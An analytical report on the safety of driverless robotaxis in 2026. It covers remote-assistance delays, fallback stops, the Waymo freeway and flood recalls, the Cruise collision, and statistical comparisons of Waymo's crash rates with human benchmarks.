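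This delay would be serious for someone trying to drive the car remotely. The image takes a quarter of a second to arrive, and the command takes about as long to return. Even with a response time of 1.2 seconds, the fastest emergency response in the studies that Banks and colleagues collected, the car would travel nearly 50 metres before it started to brake.

Waymo's staff don't do this, however. A car that needs advice has often stopped or slowed down, and the agent needs several seconds to look, think and answer. If that takes five seconds, a cyclist riding at 12 mph moves about 1.3 metres while the image travels to an agent in, say, Manila, and another 27 metres while the agent responds. The advice is out of date mainly because people take time to think, so moving the agent to Michigan would make little difference.

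Markey's office argues that every millisecond counts in a sudden emergency, but a car that needed a remote agent to get it out of one would probably crash at any of the delays in the table. It is more useful to ask how long the delays are when the connection is bad. Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its messages take longer, and a median doesn't measure how much longer the slowest ones take.

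### The school bus in Austin

The clearest public evidence on whether an ADS rejects bad advice comes from an incident in Austin, Texas. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of it, and the board has not yet determined the probable cause.

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

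The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth driver passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

Markey's office wrote that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that an ADS will ignore dangerous advice. It also asked whether the agent had a US licence and whether delay had left the agent with outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, so the case isn't evidence against using staff in the Philippines. The bus had its stop arms out both before and after the agent answered, so an image a fraction of a second old should also have shown them out. The NTSB hasn't explained why the agent said no.

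The doubt about the assurance is better founded, although it depends on which company's version is meant. Zoox told the senator that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", but the Waymo in Austin did act on such guidance. Waymo had claimed only that its ADS can reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths. The car's sensors may well have detected a clear road ahead, in which case the ADS had no collision to avoid and therefore no reason to refuse.

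An ADS can check advice only against what it can work out for itself. It can reject a path that runs into a cyclist because it detects the cyclist. It could not check the answer about the signals this way, because it had been unable to determine their state. The check is therefore weakest on the question that prompted the request. A wrong answer about traffic law may not put any object in the car's path, so the agent's answer to such a question can determine what the car does.

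The advice probably made things worse here. The car had stopped correctly, and without an answer it might have stayed until the bus left, though it might also have driven on by itself. Austin's school district had reported other Waymo cars passing stopped buses that school year, and Waymo had already recalled its software in December over the problem.

### Errors that trigger no request

Oversight requires awareness, power and time, and the agent in Michigan was unusually well placed on all three. The request showed the agent the one thing that mattered, the car would act on the answer, and it was standing still, giving the agent time to decide. Better training or clearer images might have led the agent to the right answer.

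Neither would help when the ADS makes a mistake with high confidence. If the software on East Oltorf Street had classified the bus as an ordinary parked bus, the car would have driven past without sending a request, and no agent would have known to change what it was doing.

Suppose an ADS misjudges 100 dangerous situations, requests help in 60 of them and drives on without asking in the other 40. Remote agents who answer correctly 95 percent of the time would prevent 57 errors, and flawless agents with no delay would prevent 60. These numbers are invented, but they show the limits of the dispute over licences and delays, which concerns only how well agents answer requests. Agents cannot prevent the other 40 errors because they receive no request.

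Some errors come with warning signs but leave too little time for a remote agent to help. In Tempe, Uber's software first changed its classification of Elaine Herzberg 5.2 seconds before the car hit her. Even if that change had triggered a request, an agent would have had to receive the images, make sense of a dark road and reply in time for the car to brake. In January 2026 a Waymo travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica struck a nine-year-old who had run out between stopped cars, causing minor injuries. The car braked on its own. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) says the remote agent's role was to call 911 and later direct the car to the kerb.

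Companies could try to catch more of the confident errors by having staff watch the vehicles and step in unasked, which Shi and colleagues allow for and call proactive assistance. But this would bring back the safety driver's problem of watching a machine that rarely fails, and remote staff would have to do it through a screen, without a brake pedal. Zoox says its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until the ADS sends a request.

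Alternatively, engineers could set the ADS to request help at a lower level of uncertainty. This seems more promising, but cars would stop and wait more often, companies would need more staff, and agents would answer more requests that the ADS would have resolved correctly by itself. Some of those answers would be wrong, as in Austin.

This also makes the figure that Markey wanted most harder to interpret. Waymo says that its cars make fewer requests per mile than they used to. The most likely reason is that the software has improved, but an ADS that had only become more confident would also make fewer requests. Telling the two apart would require examining the mistakes the cars make without requesting help.

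## Failing safely when nobody in the vehicle can take over

When a Level 4 vehicle can't continue, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, but the remaining risk is not necessarily small. A stopped vehicle may still be in more danger than people would accept. Brettin and colleagues therefore distinguish this condition from a safe state, which they define as a state without unreasonable risk.

The fallback can fail by stopping the vehicle in the wrong place. A vehicle may also keep driving because its software has found no reason to stop, and Waymo lost access to the freeways in 2026 because of this.

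### From detecting a fault to driving on

The vehicle first has to detect that something is wrong. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 reasons for a vehicle to break off its trip and stop. Some arise inside the vehicle, such as a failed sensor, a software error or a loss of power, and others outside it, such as flash ice, a fog bank, roadworks with temporary signals or a lost radio link. The list also includes situations that the designers dismissed as too unlikely or never imagined, and nobody can write a specific check for those.

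Next, the ADS chooses a manoeuvre. If its steering and most of its sensors still work, it can drive slowly to an exit or a car park. With less equipment working, it may only be able to reach the shoulder, and in the worst case it has to brake in its lane. All of these options require a system on board that can still drive. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a case in which an ADS made by Pony.ai switched itself off and the car hit a barrier. A system that has shut down can't carry out its own fallback, so the vehicle needs a backup with its own power and access to the brakes and steering.

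The backup must also account for other traffic. Several researchers who later worked on Brettin and colleagues' paper simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line, with another vehicle following. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the vehicle behind reacted, and concluded that, under their assumptions, this fallback was unsafe.

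Once the vehicle has stopped, it switches on its hazard lights and contacts the company's remote staff, who can talk to the passengers and send someone out. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies in California must now answer calls from emergency officials, such as police and firefighters, within 30 seconds. These officials can also mark an area electronically, and the company then has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it.

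The last step is to drive on, which the rules cover least. Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause has gone. The international standard ISO 23793-1 always requires human involvement. In Germany, the remote operator approves a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, or suggests another if the vehicle requests one. In Switzerland, if the ADS can't move off by itself, only a driver who is physically present may move the vehicle.

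Kröger and Brettin, who write mainly about privately owned cars, found that regulations and standards hardly deal with partial failures. Suppose a car has lost its backup power supply but still drives normally. Somebody has to decide whether it is safer to stop on the motorway shoulder or drive on to the next exit without a backup. A remote operator may have to decide this with incomplete data, after hours with little to do, and Kröger and Brettin think mistakes are likely.

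### Five bad places to stop

Stopping keeps a vehicle from driving into anything, but other vehicles can still hit it. The total danger depends on how often vehicles stop, how exposed they are, and how long they stay stopped. A company can therefore reduce this danger about as much by halving the time its cars spend stranded at each stop as by halving the number of stops.

Exposure is high when a car stops in a live freeway lane. If the car travelling from San Antonio to McKinney stops in a lane of Interstate 35 that carries 1,500 vehicles an hour, up to 250 drivers will come up behind it in ten minutes. Until a queue forms, anyone driving at 65 miles per hour has to notice from more than 80 metres away that the car isn't moving. An ADS that can still steer should continue to the shoulder or, preferably, to an exit. It should stop in the lane only if going on would be worse, for instance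 if the car can no longer detect what is ahead of it.

If a car develops a fault in a tunnel, driving out is usually better than stopping, unless the car is on fire or can't detect obstacles. A tunnel often has no shoulder, and smoke from a fire can't easily disperse. The radio link may also be poor, so passengers could lose contact with remote staff when they need to know whether to get out. A car that can still crawl at 20 mph would leave a one-kilometre tunnel in less than two minutes.

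Stopping on a railway crossing is worse still, because a train can't steer around a car and needs a long distance to brake. The ADS should enter the crossing only if there is room on the far side, and if a fault appears while the car is on the tracks, it should clear them before doing anything else. Stopping short of the tracks is correct but still carries some risk. In Mountain View, California, in February 2026, a Waymo was waiting at a crossing where the gates had just lifted and the red lights were still flashing. An SUV that had stopped behind it collided with the stationary Waymo, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Nobody reported an injury.

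On a flooded road, the car has to detect the water early enough to stop or turn around before reaching it. Once it is in deep water, stopping may leave its passengers in a rising current, and driving on may take them somewhere deeper.

On a remote road with no mobile coverage, a car may be able to stop well clear of the little traffic there is, but it can't call for help. Kröger and Brettin list dead spots among the reasons for a vehicle to stop, so the same gap in coverage could stop a car and prevent it from reporting where it is. If a human then has to approve the restart, the passengers wait in the heat or the snow until somebody comes along. An operator could keep its cars off such roads, but that would exclude some of the places where people most need a car. It could also let the cars restart after checking themselves, as the EU wording seems to permit, but that would rely on the system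 that has just had a problem.

A driverless car can endanger others by stopping, even when it is in no danger itself. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In Austin in 2026, a driverless car stopped in the road near the scene of a mass shooting and blocked an ambulance crew. In 2024, several cars there pulled over because of a storm but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. These reports don't establish how often this happens, but they show that a company can't judge a stop only by whether something hits the car.

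### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Pulling over is usually better than stopping in the lane. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023 it was much worse.

A hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by General Motors' Cruise. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later told NHTSA that its software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car, and was designed to move the car out of traffic after such a collision.

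The car's sudden stop was right, though Tandon and colleagues describe it as the cause of more harm. The car did the further harm a few seconds later, when it moved again before anyone had established where the woman was. A person at the wheel would probably have known that somebody was under the car, although the human driver who first hit her drove away.

The software detected the collision but misidentified its type, so it responded in a way that would have been sensible for a different kind of collision. A rule that a car must stay put after hitting a person, until a human has checked, would probably have helped, but more rules about where to stop wouldn't have. Such a stay-put rule would also leave some cars standing in traffic unnecessarily, and it would work only if the software recognised that the car had hit a person.

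California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. The DMV cited an unreasonable risk to the public and said Cruise had not at first disclosed all of its video of the accident, InsideEVs reported.

### Driving on into a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

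The sensors detected the water, but on faster roads Waymo's software could respond by slowing the vehicle without stopping it, so the fallback never started. A better sensor wouldn't necessarily have changed this, because the mistake was in the level of danger the software was set to require before ending the trip.

Waymo's first remedy, the same day, was to narrow the operating domain. It restricted driving at times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood, partly by changing its maps. This keeps cars that can't judge water well away from it, but it depends on somebody predicting where the water will be. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas in May, two weeks after the recall, because of extreme weather and cars entering flooded areas.

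### Waymo's freeway closures in 2026

The freeway problems had started earlier in April, in Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one case on 11 April and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them.

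On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade, a passenger on a ride that month, recalled signs and lights and said, "Police in the distance, and it sped up". He thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

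Waymo told NHTSA that the incursions happened because its software had failed to recognise a construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In the second case, a car could have detected the cones and still selected the closed lane, for example to keep clear of merging traffic. Either way, nothing in the ADS's calculations indicated a failure that would trigger a minimal risk manoeuvre, so the car could continue at speed towards people working on the road.

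Waymo stopped its freeway rides after the May incursions and decided on 8 June to recall the cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. The recall updated their software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone. All the recalled cars had the new software by 29 June.

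Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* says the cars returned to freeways in July, but Waymo told NHTSA that it had begun to resume freeway operations on 25 June. Both could be right if the cars first returned without public passengers.

The fix didn't last long. From 1 October to 6 November, eight cars failed to recognise lanes closed with cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's summary of the later recall filings. On 6 November Waymo narrowed the conditions under which its cars could use freeways. Three days later, three more cars drove into a work area marked with cones, and Waymo added restrictions on 10 and 11 November.

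California's DMV cited three cars that had entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Potter dates this to 5 November, so these may be different cars from the three on 9 November, or one of the dates may be wrong. The DMV also cited a Waymo that tried to pass Highway Patrol cars as they slowed traffic on Interstate 280. Video showed an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

In its order of 11 November, the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" on freeways. The ban covers testing without a driver as well as passenger service. It will stay in force until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. By the time the order became public on 17 November, Waymo had also withdrawn from freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On 19 November the company filed two more recalls,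 one for closed freeway lanes and one for police hand signals.

| Recall in 2026 | Vehicles | What the car did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, May | 3,791 | Detected deep water, slowed and drove on | Limits on where and when cars drive; final fix still in development in May |
| Freeway construction zones, June | 3,871 | Entered a closed zone and could continue at speed | New software and better handling of planned closures |
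| Closed freeway lanes, November | 4,488 | Entered a closed lane and could continue at speed | Temporary limits; final fix still in development in November |
| Police hand signals, November | 4,488 | Stopped for an officer, then drove on when traffic hid the officer | Software update, completed on 6 November |

Press counts of these events differ. CBT News reported eight incursions in Phoenix on 19 April, but Waymo's filing lists five, which brings the total for April and May to 13. Engadget put the June recall at 3,800 cars and CBS News at nearly 3,900, which look like rounded versions of the same figure. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) also reports the figure of 4,488 for the November recalls, which is higher because the fleet was larger.

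The hand-signal recall followed a collision in May. A Waymo had correctly stopped for an officer directing traffic at a junction, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. Once the way ahead was clear, it drove off and hit another vehicle. The software had recognised the instruction to stop but didn't keep the car stopped when the officer was out of view.

Waymo's main defence over the closed freeway lanes is that no collision or injury resulted, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. That matters, but 11 incursions are too few to show that they were safe. Even if each had carried a one-in-five chance of a collision, there would have been about a 9 percent chance of no collisions in all 11. The real risk was probably lower, but workers on a closed road have good reason to expect that nothing will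 come through at speed.

It is harder to tell whether the June software helped. Waymo recorded 13 incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. But its fleet had grown by then and its service area had widened in August, so its cars may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn, and the rate per mile may have fallen considerably. The DMV needed that rate less, because it had to decide whether to accept more incursions while Waymo worked on another fix.

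When the ADS doesn't notice a fault, something that doesn't share its mistake has to detect it. A list of planned closures can show that a lane is shut even if the car's cameras miss the cones, but it won't include a lane that a patrol car closed a minute ago. A separate program could compare the car's path with the flow of traffic and raise an alarm when every other vehicle is merging the other way. Both checks would sometimes stop cars that were driving correctly, which is dangerous on a freeway.

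### When one cause stops or misleads many vehicles

The seven cars that drove between the cones on 18 May ran the same software, and Waymo estimated that all the vehicles it recalled in June had the defect. When cars share a defect, one car's mistake is evidence that the others would make it too. Human drivers misread closures for many reasons, and one driver's mistake doesn't make a driver elsewhere in the city more likely to make the same one.

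In a common-cause failure, a single fault or event disables or misleads many machines at once. The cause can also come from outside the software, as in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic signals across a large part of San Francisco. Tandon and colleagues recount that Waymo cars stopped in the streets and human drivers had to swerve around them. Curry (2026) says in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* that Waymo took its cars off the road because they couldn't cope without working signals.

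Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But it said some cars had asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late.

A car that is unsure about a dark junction should probably ask for help and wait for the answer. But all the cars relied on the same remote staff, and the power cut overloaded those staff because many cars needed help at once. At 30 seconds per answer, the 70 agents Waymo reported two months later could handle only 140 requests a minute. If 700 cars asked at the same moment, the last would wait five minutes at a junction where traffic was already backing up.

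In a similar stoppage in the city's North Beach district in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in narrow streets and blocked the road. Cruise, which ran them, said a large event had overloaded the mobile network. The same dependence on a network would be far more disruptive in a fleet of thousands than it was with ten cars.

Waymo's suspension of service in four cities in May 2026 was also a fleet-wide stoppage with a single cause, but it did much less harm. The company decided to stop, so it could finish trips and send the cars somewhere sensible, whereas in the power cut and in North Beach the cars stopped wherever they were.

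A cyberattack could also be a common cause of failure. Someone who hacked one car could endanger the people in and around it, while someone who hacked a system the whole fleet relies on might affect thousands of cars at once. Kröger and Brettin include an attack on traffic management systems among their reasons for a vehicle to stop. But stopping every car is a poor response if it leaves them in live lanes, so a fleet needs a way to clear the road without the system under attack.

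Human errors are more frequent than shared failures of automated cars, but less correlated. If 1,000 human drivers each had a one-in-1,000 chance of making a dangerous error on a given day, independently of the others, they would make one such error a day on average, and ten or more on the same day only about once in nine million days. If 1,000 identical automated cars never erred separately but had a one-in-2,000 chance each day of all failing together, they would make half as many errors on average, but all 1,000 would fail on the same day about once every five and a half years.

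These numbers are invented, and human drivers' errors aren't fully independent. Fog and ice cause pile-ups, and on East Oltorf Street in Austin several human drivers passed the stopped school bus one after another. But comparing the two groups by their average number of errors misses how those errors are spread over time. A city's ambulances, tow trucks and police can cope with one error a day but not with a thousand in an hour.

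Shared software also makes repair easier. Waymo updated all 3,871 cars in the June recall in 13 days, faster than anyone could retrain thousands of human drivers. An update can spread a new defect just as quickly, so a company has good reason to try each one on a small part of its fleet first. That precaution would do little in a power cut, when cars with old and new software all reach the same junctions without working traffic lights.

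## How safe is safe enough, and what the crash record shows

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times in 2026. That same year, the company published crash figures far better than those of human drivers. A fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers would and still have a defect that nobody should accept. Whether such a fleet is safe enough depends on the standard, and people who argue about driverless cars often use different ones.

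### Four standards

Most comparisons use the average human driver as the standard. An ADS meets it if it crashes less often per mile, or hurts fewer people, than human drivers do on similar roads. But the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, which is why Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) calls the standard "way too low".

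A stricter standard is a sober, attentive driver. It matters to careful drivers because their risk is below average, so a car only slightly safer than the average driver could be more dangerous for them than driving themselves.

An ADS could also reduce total harm while hitting more cyclists. Some people would therefore require that no group be worse off than it is with human drivers.

Safety engineers usually require the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning that the remaining risk is acceptable given what they know about it and could do about it. Waymo applies this standard when deciding whether to release software, and says that its crash statistics aren't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

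The table shows a made-up ADS that meets one of these standards and fails the others.

| Injury crashes per 100 million miles | Average driver | Attentive driver | ADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a cyclist | 20 | 12 | 30 |
| All others | 300 | 180 | 180 |
| Total | 320 | 192 | 210 |

The automated driving system has about a third fewer injury crashes than the average driver but more than an attentive driver, and it injures more cyclists than either. If its engineers know why it fails to detect cyclists and could fix the problem in a week, releasing it without the fix also looks like an unreasonable risk.

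A vehicle could also crash more than the average driver and still pose quite a reasonable risk. For example, a shuttle that drives around a retirement village at 10 mph might be bumped by other cars twice as often as an ordinary car is, without anyone being hurt.

### One crash and a modelled driver

Crash rates can't show how well a car handled a particular crash. To judge that, Waymo compares the car with a simulated human driver, as it did after one of its cars collided with a nine-year-old in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026.

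According to the NTSB, the girl got out of the last car in a queue of five and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. An empty Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo claimed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

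The 14 mph figure comes from a model of a driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) introduced two papers behind this approach, one on how quickly such a driver responds when a crash is imminent and the other on how to compare an ADS with that driver. In outline, the model puts this driver in the Waymo's place, simulates braking after a realistic delay, and calculates the speed at impact.

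If both brake equally hard, at 7 metres per second squared, starting about 0.3 seconds earlier reduces the impact speed from 14 to 6 mph. This is a real benefit to the child, because a car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so the slower impact has less than a fifth of the energy.

But the modelled driver presumably starts from the same 17 mph, so the comparison leaves out the decision about how fast to drive past a school. The collision happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Braking distance increases with the square of speed, so stopping from 15 mph (15² = 225) takes less road than slowing from 17 to 6 mph (17² − 6² = 253). By this rough calculation, a Waymo travelling at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had begun to brake at the same spot and equally hard. The modelled human would have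 stopped or almost stopped from 10 mph.

This suggests that a cautious human could have done better than both the Waymo and the model. It doesn't prove that a slower car would have missed the girl, because the car would have arrived later, when she was somewhere else. NHTSA is investigating whether the Waymo was cautious enough given the children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby, according to Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck*. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed, so both 6 and 14 mph are Waymo's own figures.

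### 271 million miles against a human benchmark

Waymo's main evidence is a comparison of its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The table gives the results. Some counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, so they may be off by one or two.

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
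|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The expected numbers come from the human benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers crash in comparable conditions. Waymo starts with police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.

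It then counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human-driven cars adds two vehicles to the human count, while a collision between a Waymo and a human-driven car adds only one to Waymo's. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make Waymo look much worse than it is, because in 2022 US police recorded 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but only 1.9 crashes.

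Next, Waymo multiplies the injury rate for human drivers by almost 1.5, because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo does not make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments. Finally, it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since human drivers crash more often in dense areas.

Both sides of the comparison include crashes regardless of fault. In July 2026 a driver in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, so this one should count as a serious crash for Waymo in its next release.

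Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The newer data show the same pattern, with 15 Waymo injury crashes of this type where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

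Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road. But to match Waymo's record, an attentive driver would need to have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the average driver, counting crashes that other people cause. Some drivers may be that good, but it is a demanding target.

### Checking the benchmark

Waymo's staff wrote the 2025 study and run the data hub, so the company is judging its own product. In its defence, Waymo cites peer review and publishes the data needed to repeat the calculation. Its crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires under a Standing General Order, which makes it risky to hide a crash, but the mileage comes from Waymo alone. Waymo marks a possible serious crash as "unknown" if it can't obtain the police report in time. If three such cases turned out to be serious,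 the reduction would fall from 95 to 90 percent.

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates and irrelevant incidents left 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles from all companies. The researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent of the crashes.

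That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent), and its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower. This check isn't fully independent, because Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's mileage figures, and two of them had helped Waymo staff write a checklist for such studies.

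To account for under-reporting, Waymo adds an estimate of the human crashes missing from police records, while Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from the companies' reports. Without Waymo's correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82, so under-reporting explains only a small part of the difference between their results.

The IIHS method relies on descriptions that the companies wrote. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to read the same kind of reports. In 26 crashes where contact data showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle, the model's output matched the data only seven times, apparently because it followed the operators' wording. Jang also found that many descriptions left out facts such as police involvement.

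Police were involved in 16 percent of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged too minor to report. If the same share of Waymo's rejected crashes counted, its total would rise from 64 to about 113 and the reduction would shrink from 68 to 44 percent. Waymo would still be clearly ahead, and this adjustment is probably too harsh, since police may come to a minor crash because a driverless car is involved.

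The choice of roads makes a bigger difference, especially in San Francisco. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Removing the correction for unreported crashes lowers Waymo's benchmark only to about 4.6. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive.

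Waymo's weighting seems better in principle, because driving downtown is harder than in a quiet suburb, but it makes the result depend on more of the company's choices. By the IIHS figures, Waymo's rate of reportable crashes in San Francisco was only 35 percent lower than the human rate. Its injury rate there was still about 76 percent lower, although this is based on five crashes.

Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car. To see how much this mattered, the insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent models, it had 86 and 90 percent fewer, so newer cars explain little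 of the difference.

A better objection is that many of the cars are empty, so they have no occupants to injure. Nearly half of the driverless Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody on board. Jang found that someone was hurt in 66 percent of comparable crashes involving human drivers and 28 percent of driverless ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44 percent. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 percent of the gap between human and driverless crashes.

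Waymo replies that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that the cars also have fewer violent collisions. Empty cars benefit a city because they expose fewer people to harm, but they don't make the ride any safer for someone deciding whether to take a Waymo.

The two analyses appear to differ most on cyclists. Teoh and colleagues estimated that Waymo's crash rate with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but that estimate is based on only three crashes, and its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's newer figures, with nine injury crashes against 65 expected, are much stronger evidence that cyclists are better off. Neither source has a separate category for children or road workers, so the standard that no group be worse off has been only partly tested.

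### Other companies' records

Waymo is the only American company that publishes enough mileage to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, with or without a human supervisor, but says nobody can know the crash rates of companies that don't publish their mileage.

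Crash counts can mislead in either direction when they aren't adjusted for miles driven. Crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while Waymo's crash rate per mile has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

Cruise's crash record is a reason not to treat all driverless cars as equally safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared two Level 4 services in San Francisco, Waymo and Cruise, with human-driven ride-hailing cars, using mileage data from California regulators. Although each company had driven about a million driverless miles or less, Waymo crashed less often per mile than the human-driven cars, and Cruise crashed significantly more often.

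Jang included companies that publish no mileage by comparing how often their vehicles struck another vehicle in rear-end collisions with how often they were struck. Among human drivers, the two numbers balance out. In the more severe collisions, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. Without Waymo, the ratio was about one to seven, but the uncertainty interval was wide. These ratios suggest that driverless cars rarely run into the car ahead, but they don't measure how often a company's cars crash overall.

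There is no usable crash rate for Tesla because the million unsupervised miles it claims may include testing. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation of the Cybercab the day after its launch in Austin, but neither the investigation nor Tesla's claim is evidence of how often its cars crash.

### What three serious crashes can prove

Waymo's claim about serious injuries depends on very few crashes. Its *From the road* (2026), which covers 220 million miles up to March, reports 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a 94 percent reduction. These figures imply about 50 expected crashes and 3 actual ones.

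Counts of rare events vary by chance. Statisticians usually model them with a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each count when events happen independently at a steady average rate. Waymo would have had three or fewer serious crashes only 2.5 percent of the time if the true average over these miles were 8.77, and three or more only 2.5 percent of the time if it were 0.62. These two averages are the ends of the 95 percent interval. Compared with the 50 expected crashes, that is a reduction of between 82 and 99 percent.

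The same calculation works for the releases before and after.

| Driverless miles | Expected serious crashes | Actual | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170.7 million, to December 2025 | 38 | 3 | 92% | 77 to 98% |
| 220 million, to March 2026 | 50 | 3 | 94% | 82 to 99% |
| 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

Waymo's count of serious crashes stayed at three while its fleet drove another 100 million miles. At its earlier rate, it would have had about two more, so having none is lucky but not remarkable. Missing police reports could also have kept the count down.

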